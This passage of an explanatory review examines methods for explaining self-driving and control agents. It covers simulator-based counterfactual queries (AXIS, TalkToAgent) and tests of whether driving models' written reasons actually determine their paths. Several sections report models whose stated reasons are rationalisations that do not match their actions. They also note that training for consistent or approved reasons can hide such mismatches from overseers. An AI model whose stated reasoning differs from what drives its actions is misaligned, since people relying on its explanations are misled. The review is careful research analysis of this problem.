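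The paper illustrates this with the same lane change. The self-driving car is vehicle 0, the one that cut in is vehicle 1, and vehicle 2 is waiting at the junction. A user asks, "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?"

| Query | Simulator's result | Language model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| `what(1, 40)` | Vehicle 1 was changing lanes to the right | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
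| `remove(1)` | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| `whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40)` | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying in lane would have been less safe and less efficient |
| `what(2, 60)` | Vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1's earlier lane change had blocked its path and slowed it down.

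The second query is the best evidence that vehicle 1 mattered. It is the same test as painting out an object, except that the scene continues and the other vehicles can react. The third query shows what the car gained by moving. The last conclusion is probably right, but the query doesn't support it, because vehicle 2 could have influenced the car while giving way. Only `remove(2)` would have tested that.

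When GPT-4.1 had the log but no simulator, it wrote that vehicle 1 had moved ahead, "creating space". Vehicle 1 had actually blocked the lane.

### Five language models, ten scenarios

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten simulated driving scenarios, with up to five vehicles and 22 questions in all. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one the researchers had written. It also used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the explaining model alone and the second is for the same model with AXIS.

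| Language model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With AXIS, correctness rose for all five models, by about a quarter to two thirds of a point on the five-point scale. The paper's summary reports a gain of at least 7.7 per cent relative to the score without AXIS. With only 22 questions, no single model's gain is clearly beyond chance, but it is encouraging that all five improved.

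The comparison also favours AXIS because the researchers reported its explanation from the best round, chosen using the judge's own scores, while the language model alone had one attempt. Their scores for individual scenarios imply a mean gain of about 0.2 points instead of 0.4 when averaged over all rounds, and almost none for Llama or DeepSeek-R1. That average slightly understates AXIS's performance, because it includes early rounds in which the model had run only one or two queries.

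When the models wrote their explanations with a simulator, the judge predicted goals more accurately for four of the five models and equally well for the fifth. Across all five, its accuracy rose from 52 per cent without the simulator to 65 per cent with it. The judge was right 56 per cent of the time with no explanation, so the explanations written without a simulator did not help it.

Accuracy in predicting the next action barely changed, at 53 per cent without AXIS and 57 per cent with it. Two models improved and three got worse. An explanation of why a car changed lanes need not contain much about what it will do next. The researchers also suggest that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer explanations with more causes, which confused the judge.

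AXIS did worst at explaining unusual situations. In one scenario, a vehicle slows as if to let others pass, then drives on and causes a collision. The language models mostly ignored this irrational behaviour and never proposed a simulation in which a vehicle broke the rules. In another, the self-driving car stops because a vehicle on the main road has stopped, which suggests that a third vehicle is coming from behind a building. The models could have used an `add` query to test for a hidden vehicle, and the prompt included a warning that there might be one, but they either missed it or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden.

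The models sometimes chose poor queries in ordinary scenes too. In later rounds, Llama would remove a vehicle unrelated to its earlier queries, then write an explanation from that result alone. The researchers say DeepSeek-V3 scored low on correctness because it neglected `remove` and `whatif`. But it gained more from AXIS than three of the other four models, so this can't be the whole reason. Models with up to 7 billion parameters copied text from the prompt and proposed no useful queries.

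### What a language-model judge can establish

A language model is fairly good at comparing an explanation with evidence it is given. In *SimXAI* (2026), a judge model agreed with people about 90 per cent of the time on whether a reply matched the output of an explanation tool. The correctness score for AXIS comes from a similar comparison, so it is decent evidence that the explanations name the causes the researchers had in mind, but not that the researchers were right about the planner.

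Judges are less reliable without such a reference. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of models that make predictions from tables of data. Its ratings correlated fairly well with those of 48 people (0.69). But its ratings of faithfulness had a correlation of −0.13 with the results of a removal test, which deletes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. A judge can therefore predict what people will think of an explanation without detecting whether it is faithful.

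GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings depended mostly on which method had produced the explanation. Because the prompt named the method, GPT-5.4 may have been rating each method's reputation.

The judges' scores may not even match human opinion. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the scores of any of its three judges and the results of a user study. Two judges agreed closely about which explanations were trustworthy, but the third's scores were unrelated to theirs. In the AXIS study, the judge's preference scores fell for three of the five models. It often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, details most passengers would not want. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge the bias and recommend a study with people.

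AXIS could check some claims without a judge because it has a simulator. If an explanation implies that the car would have stayed in its lane without vehicle 1, a program can remove vehicle 1 and rerun the simulation to check. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test for explanations of language models, based on whether the explanations help to predict behaviour in altered cases.

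### From a description in words to a new policy

The `whatif` query works with named manoeuvres. A factory operator might ask for something vaguer, such as a more cautious way of running a pump. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for such questions and tested on a simulated plant with two pumps and four connected water tanks. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning sets the pumps' voltages to keep the two lower tanks at their target levels.

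TalkToAgent gives a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, five separate roles:

- The *coordinator* reads the question and chooses an explanation tool.
- The *coder* writes any program the tool needs.
- The *evaluator* checks whether the program did what the user asked.
- The *debugger* suggests corrections when the program crashes or fails the check.
- The *explainer* puts the tool's results into words.

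One tool calculates Shapley values to find which measurements influenced a voltage. Another runs the simulation forward and splits the expected reward into parts to show what the agent could gain and when. The other tools simulate three kinds of alternatives.

The simplest alternative fixes a voltage for a period, as in "What if we set the voltage of pump 1 to 2.5?" The second kind changes the agent's style. For a request like "more conservative", the system smooths the voltages with

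$$a'_t=a'_{t-1}+\alpha\,(a_t-a'_{t-1}),$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's voltage at step $t$ and $a'_t$ is the new one. If the agent jumps from 2 volts to 6 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the alternative goes to 3.2, then 4.0, then 4.6. The coordinator picks a value of $\alpha$ to suit the user's word, below 1 for "calm" and above 1 for "bold".

The third kind replaces the agent with a new policy. In one example, the user asks about a controller that switches each pump between 1 and 8 volts, depending on whether the matching tank is above or below its target. The coder writes the controller as a Python program, which runs the pumps for 200 simulated seconds before the trained agent resumes control. One tank falls sharply below its target and the other overshoots, so the reward is lower.

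The explainer gave the aggressive switching as the reason, but another possible reason is how the user's controller paired the pumps with the tanks. In a separate answer, the Shapley values indicated that the trained agent set pump 1 mainly by the error in tank 2, and pump 2 by the error in tank 1. The user's controller set pump 1 by the error in tank 1, and pump 2 by the error in tank 2. Simulating the same switching with the pairs swapped would help show which difference mattered.

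### How often TalkToAgent got it right

Kim, Chen and colleagues wrote 90 test questions and measured how often the coordinator chose the right kind of tool. GPT-4.1 was right 97.5 per cent of the time with a few examples in the prompt and 96.6 per cent without them. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7 and 85.0 per cent. Most errors were on questions about style, some of which were ambiguous. For instance, "Keep the same action" could be a request about style or about a fixed voltage. GPT-4.1 also filled in the tools' settings correctly every time.

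Writing new policies was harder. The researchers gave the system ten such requests in each of seven runs, with up to ten attempts per request. Without the debugger, the coder often repeated the same programming error until it ran out of attempts. The debugger reduced both attempts and failures. The evaluator caught subtler mistakes, such as a program that didn't always set pump 1 to its maximum when the water was below the level the user specified.

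But the evaluator is also a language model, and a program counted as a success if it ran and the evaluator accepted it. The paper doesn't report how often the evaluator accepted a wrong program. For a rule about voltages and water levels, a few lines of ordinary code could check every step exactly.

The researchers reviewed the explainer's text only qualitatively, with no user study, and one printed answer is misleading. A user asked why the agent didn't do the opposite to limit the water in tank 1 first moving the wrong way after a change of target. The researchers report that, in simulation, the opposite action immediately eased this problem in tank 1 but made it worse in tank 2. But the answer printed in the supplement is that the opposite action "amplifies the inverse response". A user would conclude that it doesn't help tank 1, when it does help there but does too much harm in tank 2.

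### The simulator, the policy and the chosen alternative

All these answers depend on the simulator. AXIS has an easy case because its simulator uses the same planning methods that produced the original driving. On a real road, the simulated van might brake when a human driver would not. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues tested part of this problem by gradually replacing CEMA's predictions about other vehicles with uniform guesses, and the causes it ranked highest hardly changed. This suggests that CEMA can tolerate uncertain predictions, but the test did not cover a simulator with the wrong physics or no pedestrians. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning agents only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

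A language model may not notice a bad simulation. *World Models Meet Language Models* (2026) lets a language model consult a learned simulator, and its list of likely failures includes accepting misleading simulations and relying too much on weak ones. One sensible precaution is to replay the event in the simulator with nothing changed. If the simulated car doesn't change lanes as the real one did, its behaviour in a simulation without vehicle 1 is weak evidence of what the real car would have done.

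Access to the policy matters most for questions about what influenced the agent. To show what the car would do without vehicle 1, the simulator has to run the car's policy or a good copy of it. A copy trained from the log would have the same risks as Zhang and colleagues' decision trees. Simulating what would happen if the car were forced to stay in its lane depends less on the policy, since the simulator mainly has to predict the other vehicles.

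Even with a perfect simulator, showing that an alternative would have been worse doesn't always explain why the agent rejected it. IGP2 compares simulated futures before it acts, so "staying in lane would have been slower" is close to how it decided. The network that controls the pumps makes no such comparison when it sets a voltage. A lower reward for the alternative shows that the network's action was better, but the network may have responded to something else, as the Pong agents did when they won by following the opponent's paddle.

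The answer can also depend on which alternative the system simulates. `remove` takes out one vehicle at a time, so it would miss the influence of the two approaching cars in the earlier T-junction example. The question "Why did you not overtake?" doesn't specify when. Pulling out at once might have caused a collision with the van, while waiting four seconds might have been safe. If the language model simulates only the first option, it will answer that the car stayed back to avoid a collision, and the passenger won't learn that the car missed a safe chance to pass. An answer such as "Pulling out straight away would have caused a collision" at least shows which alternative the system tried.

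## When a driving model writes its reasons first, do they steer the car?

Some driving models write a reason before they act, whereas AXIS and TalkToAgent look for one afterwards. When a pedestrian steps onto a crossing, such a model might write "Slow down for the pedestrian on the crossing" and then output a path for the next few seconds. This is a *vision-language-action model*, a single model that takes in images, writes text and outputs actions. If the path depends on the sentence, a passenger can read the reason the car is acting on. Otherwise, the sentence may be a rationalisation, even though the model wrote it before the path.

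The idea of writing the reasons first goes back at least to 2020, when Jinkyu Kim and colleagues published *Advisable Learning for Self-Driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*. In their 2018 system, a driving network predicted the controls before the system wrote its text. The new system first described what was in view and stated a response, as in "I see a pedestrian crossing, so I stop", then predicted the controls accordingly.

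Writing the reason first allows it to steer the car but doesn't force it to. Let $o$ be the camera images and the car's recent motion, $z$ the written reason and $a$ the path. The model works in two stages:

$$P(z,a\mid o)=P(z\mid o)\,P(a\mid z,o).$$

The second factor still contains $o$, so the path can come from the sentence, directly from the images and the car's motion, or from both.

### How the text reaches the path

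Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe three designs. In AutoVLA, one language model writes its reasoning and then, in the same sequence, outputs symbols from a fixed list, each standing for a short movement of the car. The reasoning text is part of the model's input when it picks each movement.

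The Alpamayo models, from the chip company NVIDIA, divide the job. A language model writes one sentence, which NVIDIA calls a "chain of causation", and a second network called the action expert produces the path. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the first of these models, the action expert starts with random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart. It then refines them in ten steps:

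$$a_{t+0.1}=a_t+0.1\,v(a_t,o,z).$$

Here $t$ measures progress through the refinement from 0 to 1, and $v$ is the correction the action expert computes. The correction depends on both the sentence $z$ and the language model's internal results for the images and the car's motion, so the action expert can use information that the sentence leaves out.

ORION has the least direct connection between its written reasons and the car's path. Its language model answers a series of questions about the scene, then passes a list of numbers to a separate planner. The planner uses those numbers instead of the text, so changing the text affects the path only if it changes the numbers.

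### Reasons written by someone who knew the outcome

A model needs many examples to learn to write such sentences. NVIDIA made its examples from recordings of human driving, and the resulting dataset has 700,000 video segments. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier datasets for vague advice such as "be cautious" and for reasons that cite events the driver could not yet have seen. NVIDIA's procedure for human annotators is meant to prevent both:

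1. Find a clip in which the car changes what it is doing, and mark a moment about half a second before the change.
2. Watch only the two seconds before that moment, and list what might matter, such as a stopped vehicle or a red light.
3. Watch the next six seconds, and pick the car's decision from a fixed list, such as "yield" or "lane change".
4. Write a sentence that explains the decision using only the items from step 2.

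Human-verified examples make up about a tenth of the data. Models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest by a similar procedure, using the car's actual path as one input.

This keeps future events out of the reasons, but they are still rationalisations, like those in the BDD-X dataset. The model learns its paths from the driver and its reasons from an onlooker. Nothing in this stage of training requires the path to depend on the reason. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that a model trained only this way may give reasons that contradict its path or mention things that aren't there.

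The newer Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters, can label recordings with reasons. According to NVIDIA, its input by default includes the path the car went on to take. If a recording lacks that path, the example code has the model predict one and then write a reason for it, as if the car had driven it. This may be a practical way to produce training data, but the reason again comes after the action.

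NVIDIA's own benchmark compares a model's driving reasons with reference labels, so, like the text scores for BDD-X, it is a weak measure of faithfulness. The general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scores 0.502 on it, above Alpamayo 2 Super's 0.433, although GPT-5.5 does not help choose Alpamayo's path.

### Rewriting the reason while the scene stays the same

Manalu and colleagues tested how much the text matters in four released models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reasoning, edited it, put the edited version in place of the original and had the model produce a path from the same images. They used five edits:

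- **Delete** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with meaningless full stops and line breaks of the same length.
- **Swap** inserts the decision sentence from another scene.
- **Mistake** has a language model rewrite the decision, for instance from nudging left around a truck to nudging right.
- **Negate** uses a template to reverse the decision, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the path is clear.

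A path can shift a little whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning doesn't. The researchers therefore also tested a paraphrase of each original text and subtracted its effect. If $d$ is the average distance between corresponding points on the original path and the new one, the effect of an edit $T$ is

$$\Delta_T=d_T-d_{\text{paraphrase}}.$$

Suppose that reversing the decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and rewording the decision moves it by 0.3 metres. Reversing the decision then moves the path 0.6 metres more than rewording does.

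For comparison, the researchers also blanked the camera images, which moved the paths by an average of 2.4 to 3.3 metres, depending on the model and dataset. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of this distance. The tests covered 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
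| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

AutoVLA has the most direct connection between text and path, but its path depended more on whether there was any meaningful text than on which decision the text contained. ORION showed a similar pattern, and the mistake edit affected its path no more than a paraphrase did. Only one of the three edits that changed the decision had a clear effect on Alpamayo-R1. All three should affect a model that acts on the meaning, so the wording of the rewritten sentences may have contributed to this result.

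Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to all three, and its 19.46 per cent for the mistake edit is the largest effect of changed content in the study. Yet deleting its text made almost no difference. The sentence and the images may each be enough on their own, as with the two approaching cars at the T-junction. Deleting the sentence would then miss an influence that shows up when the sentence is made false.

Blanking gives only a rough basis for comparison, because a driving model may respond erratically to blank images. The absolute distances are also hard to interpret. The mistake edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average. That would be far too little if the edit changed the stated action from stopping to driving on. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds if it keeps its speed, and 32 metres if it brakes evenly to a stop. But 2.1 metres would be more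 than enough if the edit only changed a nudge left to a nudge right. The published averages mix such cases, and they measure only how far the path moved, not whether it moved to match the new text.

A weak response to false text can also be a sign of good driving. If someone changes "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear", a safe car should still stop, because the pedestrian is in the images. A sentence the car can override is less useful as an explanation, but a car that followed every sentence would be dangerous whenever its language model made a mistake.

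### Removing the object the model named

Editing the written reason tests whether it affects the car's path, but not whether it is true. Suppose the network's internal response to a pedestrian produces both the sentence and the decision to brake. Editing the sentence would then leave the path unchanged, even though the sentence correctly names the pedestrian as the cause. Testing whether the reason is true requires removing the pedestrian from the scene and checking whether the car still brakes.

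Manalu and colleagues used an image-editing model called ObjectClear to erase objects that AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models had named in their reasons. They left out ORION because it runs on DriveLM scenes, which rarely contain a single removable object that explains the manoeuvre. ObjectClear removed each object, along with its shadows and reflections, from every frame and camera view in which it appeared. The researchers discarded edits that left traces, such as the red glow of an erased car's rear lights. They kept 104 objects for AutoVLA, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 157 for Alpamayo-1.5, then had the models write new reasons and produce new paths.

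None of the new reasons treated the erased object as present. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test, since a program that only captions images would also stop mentioning an erased truck. The paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

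The finding about mismatches comes from the researchers' own inspection of the paths and texts. They don't report how many mismatches they found or how well different inspectors agreed. They also don't report how far the paths moved when the named object was erased. That distance would best show whether the object mattered, but it would need a comparison, such as the effect of erasing an object of similar size that the model had not named.

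### Left, right and bends in the road

In a third test, Manalu and colleagues did not change the text or images. They took scenes in which a model wrote that it would move left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side of the car's starting position.

| Model and dataset | Ended on the stated side | Share | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
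| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | – |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

ORION stated a direction in too few scenes to support a conclusion. On these figures, a passenger who read Alpamayo's reasons could predict its direction only about as well as by tossing a coin.

However, the endpoint is a poor measure for small movements. Suppose the road bends gently to the right with a radius $R$ of 500 metres, and the car follows it for a distance $s$ of 64 metres. If $n$ is how far left of the lane's centre the car finishes, its sideways position is roughly

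$$y\approx n-\frac{s^2}{2R}=n-4.1\text{ m},$$

where positive values are to the left. A car that nudges half a metre left to pass a parked van does exactly what it wrote, yet it ends 3.6 metres to the right. The test would count this as a contradiction. Foutter and colleagues, whose work on driving reasons came up earlier, warn about this problem in their labelling instructions: on a curving road, sideways movement alone is no evidence of a manoeuvre.

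The measure can be unreliable on straight roads too. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge as a temporary offset, so after 6.4 seconds the car may be back in the middle of its lane. Then $n$ is close to zero, and tiny variations decide which side the path ends on. If most of Alpamayo's stated moves were nudges, we would expect agreement of about 50 per cent and a median gap near zero even if the model always did what it wrote. We would also expect those results if its text were irrelevant to its steering. Manalu and colleagues don't report how many of the moves were nudges, so we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

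AutoVLA's 7-metre gap suggests that its stated moves included many full turns, and the endpoint works well for those. But AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the model may write "left" and drive left without the text affecting its path. That would fit its weak response to edited decisions.

A fairer test would measure the car's position relative to its lane throughout the path. Another would compare the paths after "nudge left" and "nudge right" in the same scene. Both follow the same road, so the effect of the bend cancels out. The mistake edits have already produced many such pairs.

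### Which Alpamayo had reinforcement learning?

Manalu and colleagues use their two Alpamayo models to compare training methods. They write that Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 both learned from examples, and that the only difference is that Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. If so, reinforcement learning might explain why Alpamayo-1.5 responded more consistently to edited decisions.

The *Alpamayo-R1* paper instead describes reinforcement learning as the last of three training stages, with rewards for a good path, for reasoning close to the reference text, and for agreement between text and path. For the agreement reward, a program breaks the path into simple movements such as "steer left" and "gentle decelerate", and works out the intended behaviour from the text. The reward is 1 if the movements match the intended behaviour in both speed and direction, and 0 otherwise. The paper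 reports that the reinforcement learning stage improved agreement by 37 per cent.

The most likely explanation is that the paper describes a different version from the public download. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the information page for the download, which NVIDIA renamed from Alpamayo-R1, doesn't mention reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) lists it as a feature of that model. The omission from the first page isn't proof, but it fits the account by Manalu and colleagues. Their claim that nothing else differs is wrong, because Alpamayo-1.5 also uses a newer language model, Cosmos-Reason2. Either the reinforcement learning or the newer language model could have made Alpamayo-1.5 more sensitive to the text.

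The agreement reward wouldn't show whether the written reasons steer the car. A model can earn the same reward by making its path follow the text or by learning to write text that predicts the path it was already going to take.

### What Foutter and colleagues count as faithful

Foutter and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by reviewing the reasons that Alpamayo-1.5 wrote for the same 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasons differed and whether they fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

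The link between better reasons and better paths was weak. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the newer version also wrote the better reason. But the paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse, so reinforcement learning could improve the driving without improving the explanation. Some of the six categories contained few of the 200 samples, and Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive.

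Their definition of a faithful explanation is strict. The model writes a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a manoeuvre ($z_3$), and each step must depend only on the one before:

$$P(a,z\mid o)=P(z_1\mid o)\,P(z_2\mid z_1)\,P(z_3\mid z_2)\,P(a\mid z_3).$$

The images $o$ appear only in the first factor, so they can affect the car's action only through the manoeuvre. If someone changes the manoeuvre from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right.

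A good driving model probably couldn't fully meet this standard with text this short. "Yield, lane keeping" doesn't specify how hard to brake, so the model must get that information elsewhere to plan the path. CW-Net has the same problem with concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle". A practical standard would require the text to determine the manoeuvre but let the images determine the details of the path.

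Testing the strict definition means intervening in the text, which Foutter and colleagues consider impractical as a training target. They use five consistency checks instead:

1. Does the scene description fit the camera image?
2. Does the justification follow from the scene description?
3. Does the manoeuvre follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
5. Does the path also fit the justification?

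The fifth check catches cases that the fourth misses. For example, if the justification mentions slowing to a stop but the manoeuvre is only "follow lead vehicle", a path at steady speed could pass the fourth check and fail the fifth.

### Training with Pinocchio

To make the checks fast enough for training, the researchers built a critic called Pinocchio. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 examples, some with deliberate errors such as a justification for a different manoeuvre, and then trained a smaller vision-language model on those labels. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio's accuracy, averaged equally over consistent and inconsistent examples, was 87 per cent overall. It was lowest, at 78 per cent, on whether the justification follows from the scene.

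During reinforcement learning, a driving model earned a reward of roughly

$$-\text{ADE}+\sum_{k=1}^{5}\log c_k,$$

where ADE is the average distance from the human driver's path and $c_k$ is the probability Pinocchio gives that check $k$ passes. A check with a probability of 0.9 costs the model 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 costs it 2.3. A small further reward kept the output in the right format.

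The table shows how models trained on American scenes performed on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. All the models started from the one in the first row. Training rewarded the third model for reasons that a language-model judge found to match reference reasons.

| Reward in training | Path error (ADE) | All five checks passed | Scene fits image | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
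| Path accuracy only | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Match with reference reasons | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio and path accuracy | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio raised the share of fully consistent outputs by 18 percentage points over training for path accuracy alone, though its path error was about 4 per cent higher. The gain over training with reference reasons was 4 points, and most of it came from the two checks on the path. Pinocchio's model did worse on the check most relevant to named objects, which a description can fail by naming a car that isn't there. Nearly a third of its scene descriptions did not fit the image.

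Gemini supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and also graded the final models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning Gemini's preferences, including its mistakes.

Foutter and colleagues also used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes. Pinocchio's model gave a reason and a path that both responded appropriately to the hazard and matched each other in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which the researchers describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. Scored separately, the paths of Pinocchio's model responded to the hazard in 31.8 per cent of scenes and its reasons in 18.2 per cent. In most of the scenes where the car reacted, its written reason did not properly account for the reaction, so the hazard must have affected the path by some route other than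 a correct written reason.

### How a consistent reason can still be a rationalisation

Suppose a car approaches a red light while a pedestrian waits to cross. The model describes both, writes that it must give way to the pedestrian, chooses "yield" and brakes. This output passes all five checks. But if the model brakes for every red light and ignores pedestrians, the reason it wrote is not why it braked.

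Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful explanation always passes their checks, assuming the checks make no mistakes. They also acknowledge that an unfaithful explanation can pass, since a model can compute its path without using the text and still write reasons that fit, so the checks can only rule explanations out. Training a model to pass the checks also removes visible contradictions that would have alerted a reader. If the path still doesn't depend on the text, the remaining false reasons will be harder to spot.

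### The decoupling hypothesis

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, propose that this is the normal result of current training. Under their *reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis*, the model plans its path mainly from text inputs about the car's speed, recent positions and route, and the written reasoning is a by-product. To test this, they created about 50,000 examples from recorded driving, with reasoning written by GPT-4.1, and trained models with different parts of the data missing. The open-loop score compares the model's path with the human driver's, and the closed-loop score comes from letting the model drive in simulation. Both scores are out of 100 and cover the next three seconds.

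| Training data | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Images, car's motion and route, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images, car's motion and route | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Car's motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the model's written reasons made no real difference to its performance, even when the images were left out too. But leaving out the car's motion and route made it perform much worse.

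Other tests supported the same conclusion. When the researchers added a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed, the end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. When they mirrored the car's recent positions, the model still wrote correct reasons, but its plan contradicted them in every output the researchers inspected. For example, it gave reasons for a left turn while planning a right turn.

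Contrary to what Manalu and colleagues argue, the current version of Song and colleagues' paper includes a test that changes the reasoning of a finished model. The test replaced the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and the open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. This is good evidence that the stated decision had little influence, although the path could have followed the rest of the reasoning, which stayed in place.

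The hypothesis is well supported for these models, but reasoning could make little difference in these tests because a car's position over the next three seconds mostly follows from its current motion. If a model can score 92.9 without images, the benchmark rarely requires visual information, let alone reasoning about it. Song and colleagues partly attribute the high scores to weak benchmarks. The main results also include no model trained on images alone, without reasoning, so they don't show whether reasoning helps once the shortcut is removed. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, but they rewarded accurate paths and the right format, not whether the paths followed the text.

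The hypothesis looks too strong as a claim about all driving models. Alpamayo-1.5's path changed modestly with the content of its reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* also reports that training with reasons improved driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.994 metres for a model trained on paths alone. But a third model, trained to name its movements without giving reasons, reached 0.928 metres, so about half of the improvement was possible without reasons. The other half may come from what the network learned while training to explain its driving, rather than from the reasons it writes while driving.

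In November 2026, NVIDIA released the newest driving model in the family, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has 2 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a car's own computer. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains that the model writes reasons only when needed, to save computation during routine driving. Reinforcement learning in simulation improved its driving by 48.9 per cent. NVIDIA uses a model called AlpaJudge, calibrated against human judgements, to score the reasons and reward good ones in training. In December, NVIDIA (2026) added a version for robots, including humanoids.

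Rewarding a model for reasons that people approve of could make its reasons more convincing without making them more faithful. If the model can drive with or without a written reason, developers could easily test the text's influence by running the same scenes with no reason, the model's own reason and a false one. If all three paths matched, the text would not be steering the car. If only the false reason changed the path, the text would have some influence but would normally add nothing to what the images already provide.

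## What makes an explanation usable by someone without training?

A sentence can correctly name what made a car brake and still be of little use to the person in the back seat. "The car braked because the predicted gap fell below the threshold" may be faithful, but it won't help a passenger guess whether the car will brake for the next cyclist. Researchers who test explanations on people measure four different outcomes:

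- *Preference* is which explanation people choose, or how highly they rate it.
- *Felt understanding* is how well people think they understand the agent.
- *Correct prediction* is how often people can tell what the agent will do next.
- *Justified trust* means relying on the agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

A questionnaire is enough to measure preference and felt understanding. To measure how well people predict the agent's actions, researchers need situations in which they know what the agent does next. To measure justified trust, they need an agent that sometimes makes mistakes.

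### The explanation people like and the one that helps

*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) measured several of these outcomes in one experiment. In four short clips, 231 people watched a simulated car on a three-lane motorway and predicted its next actions. They then tried again with an explanation of the car's whole policy, which each person received in one of four formats: a drawn decision tree, text generated from the tree, a simplified version of that text, or program code.

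The researchers estimate that people with the tree got about one more of the four predictions right than people with either kind of text. But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, so a developer who relied on ratings alone would have chosen a format that was worse for prediction. The format made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the car.

The tree's lead may not hold for every reader. The simplified text did better relative to the tree among people with less computer science experience. Only 46 participants reported any such experience, and it is unclear from the published estimates how much of the lead remained for everyone else.

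Zhang and colleagues found a similar split in 2025 with their search-and-rescue agents. They asked 29 university students to watch an agent, predict its next move, read an explanation and predict again. The explanations came from four sources:

- a language model that received the decision path
- a language model that received examples of the agent's states and actions
- a template that spelled out the path condition by condition
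- a human expert

Students predicted significantly better with the language model's account of the path than with the template, the example-based text or no explanation, and about as well as with the expert's text. The comparison with the expert's text rests on just 16 cases in which only one of the two led to a correct prediction, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

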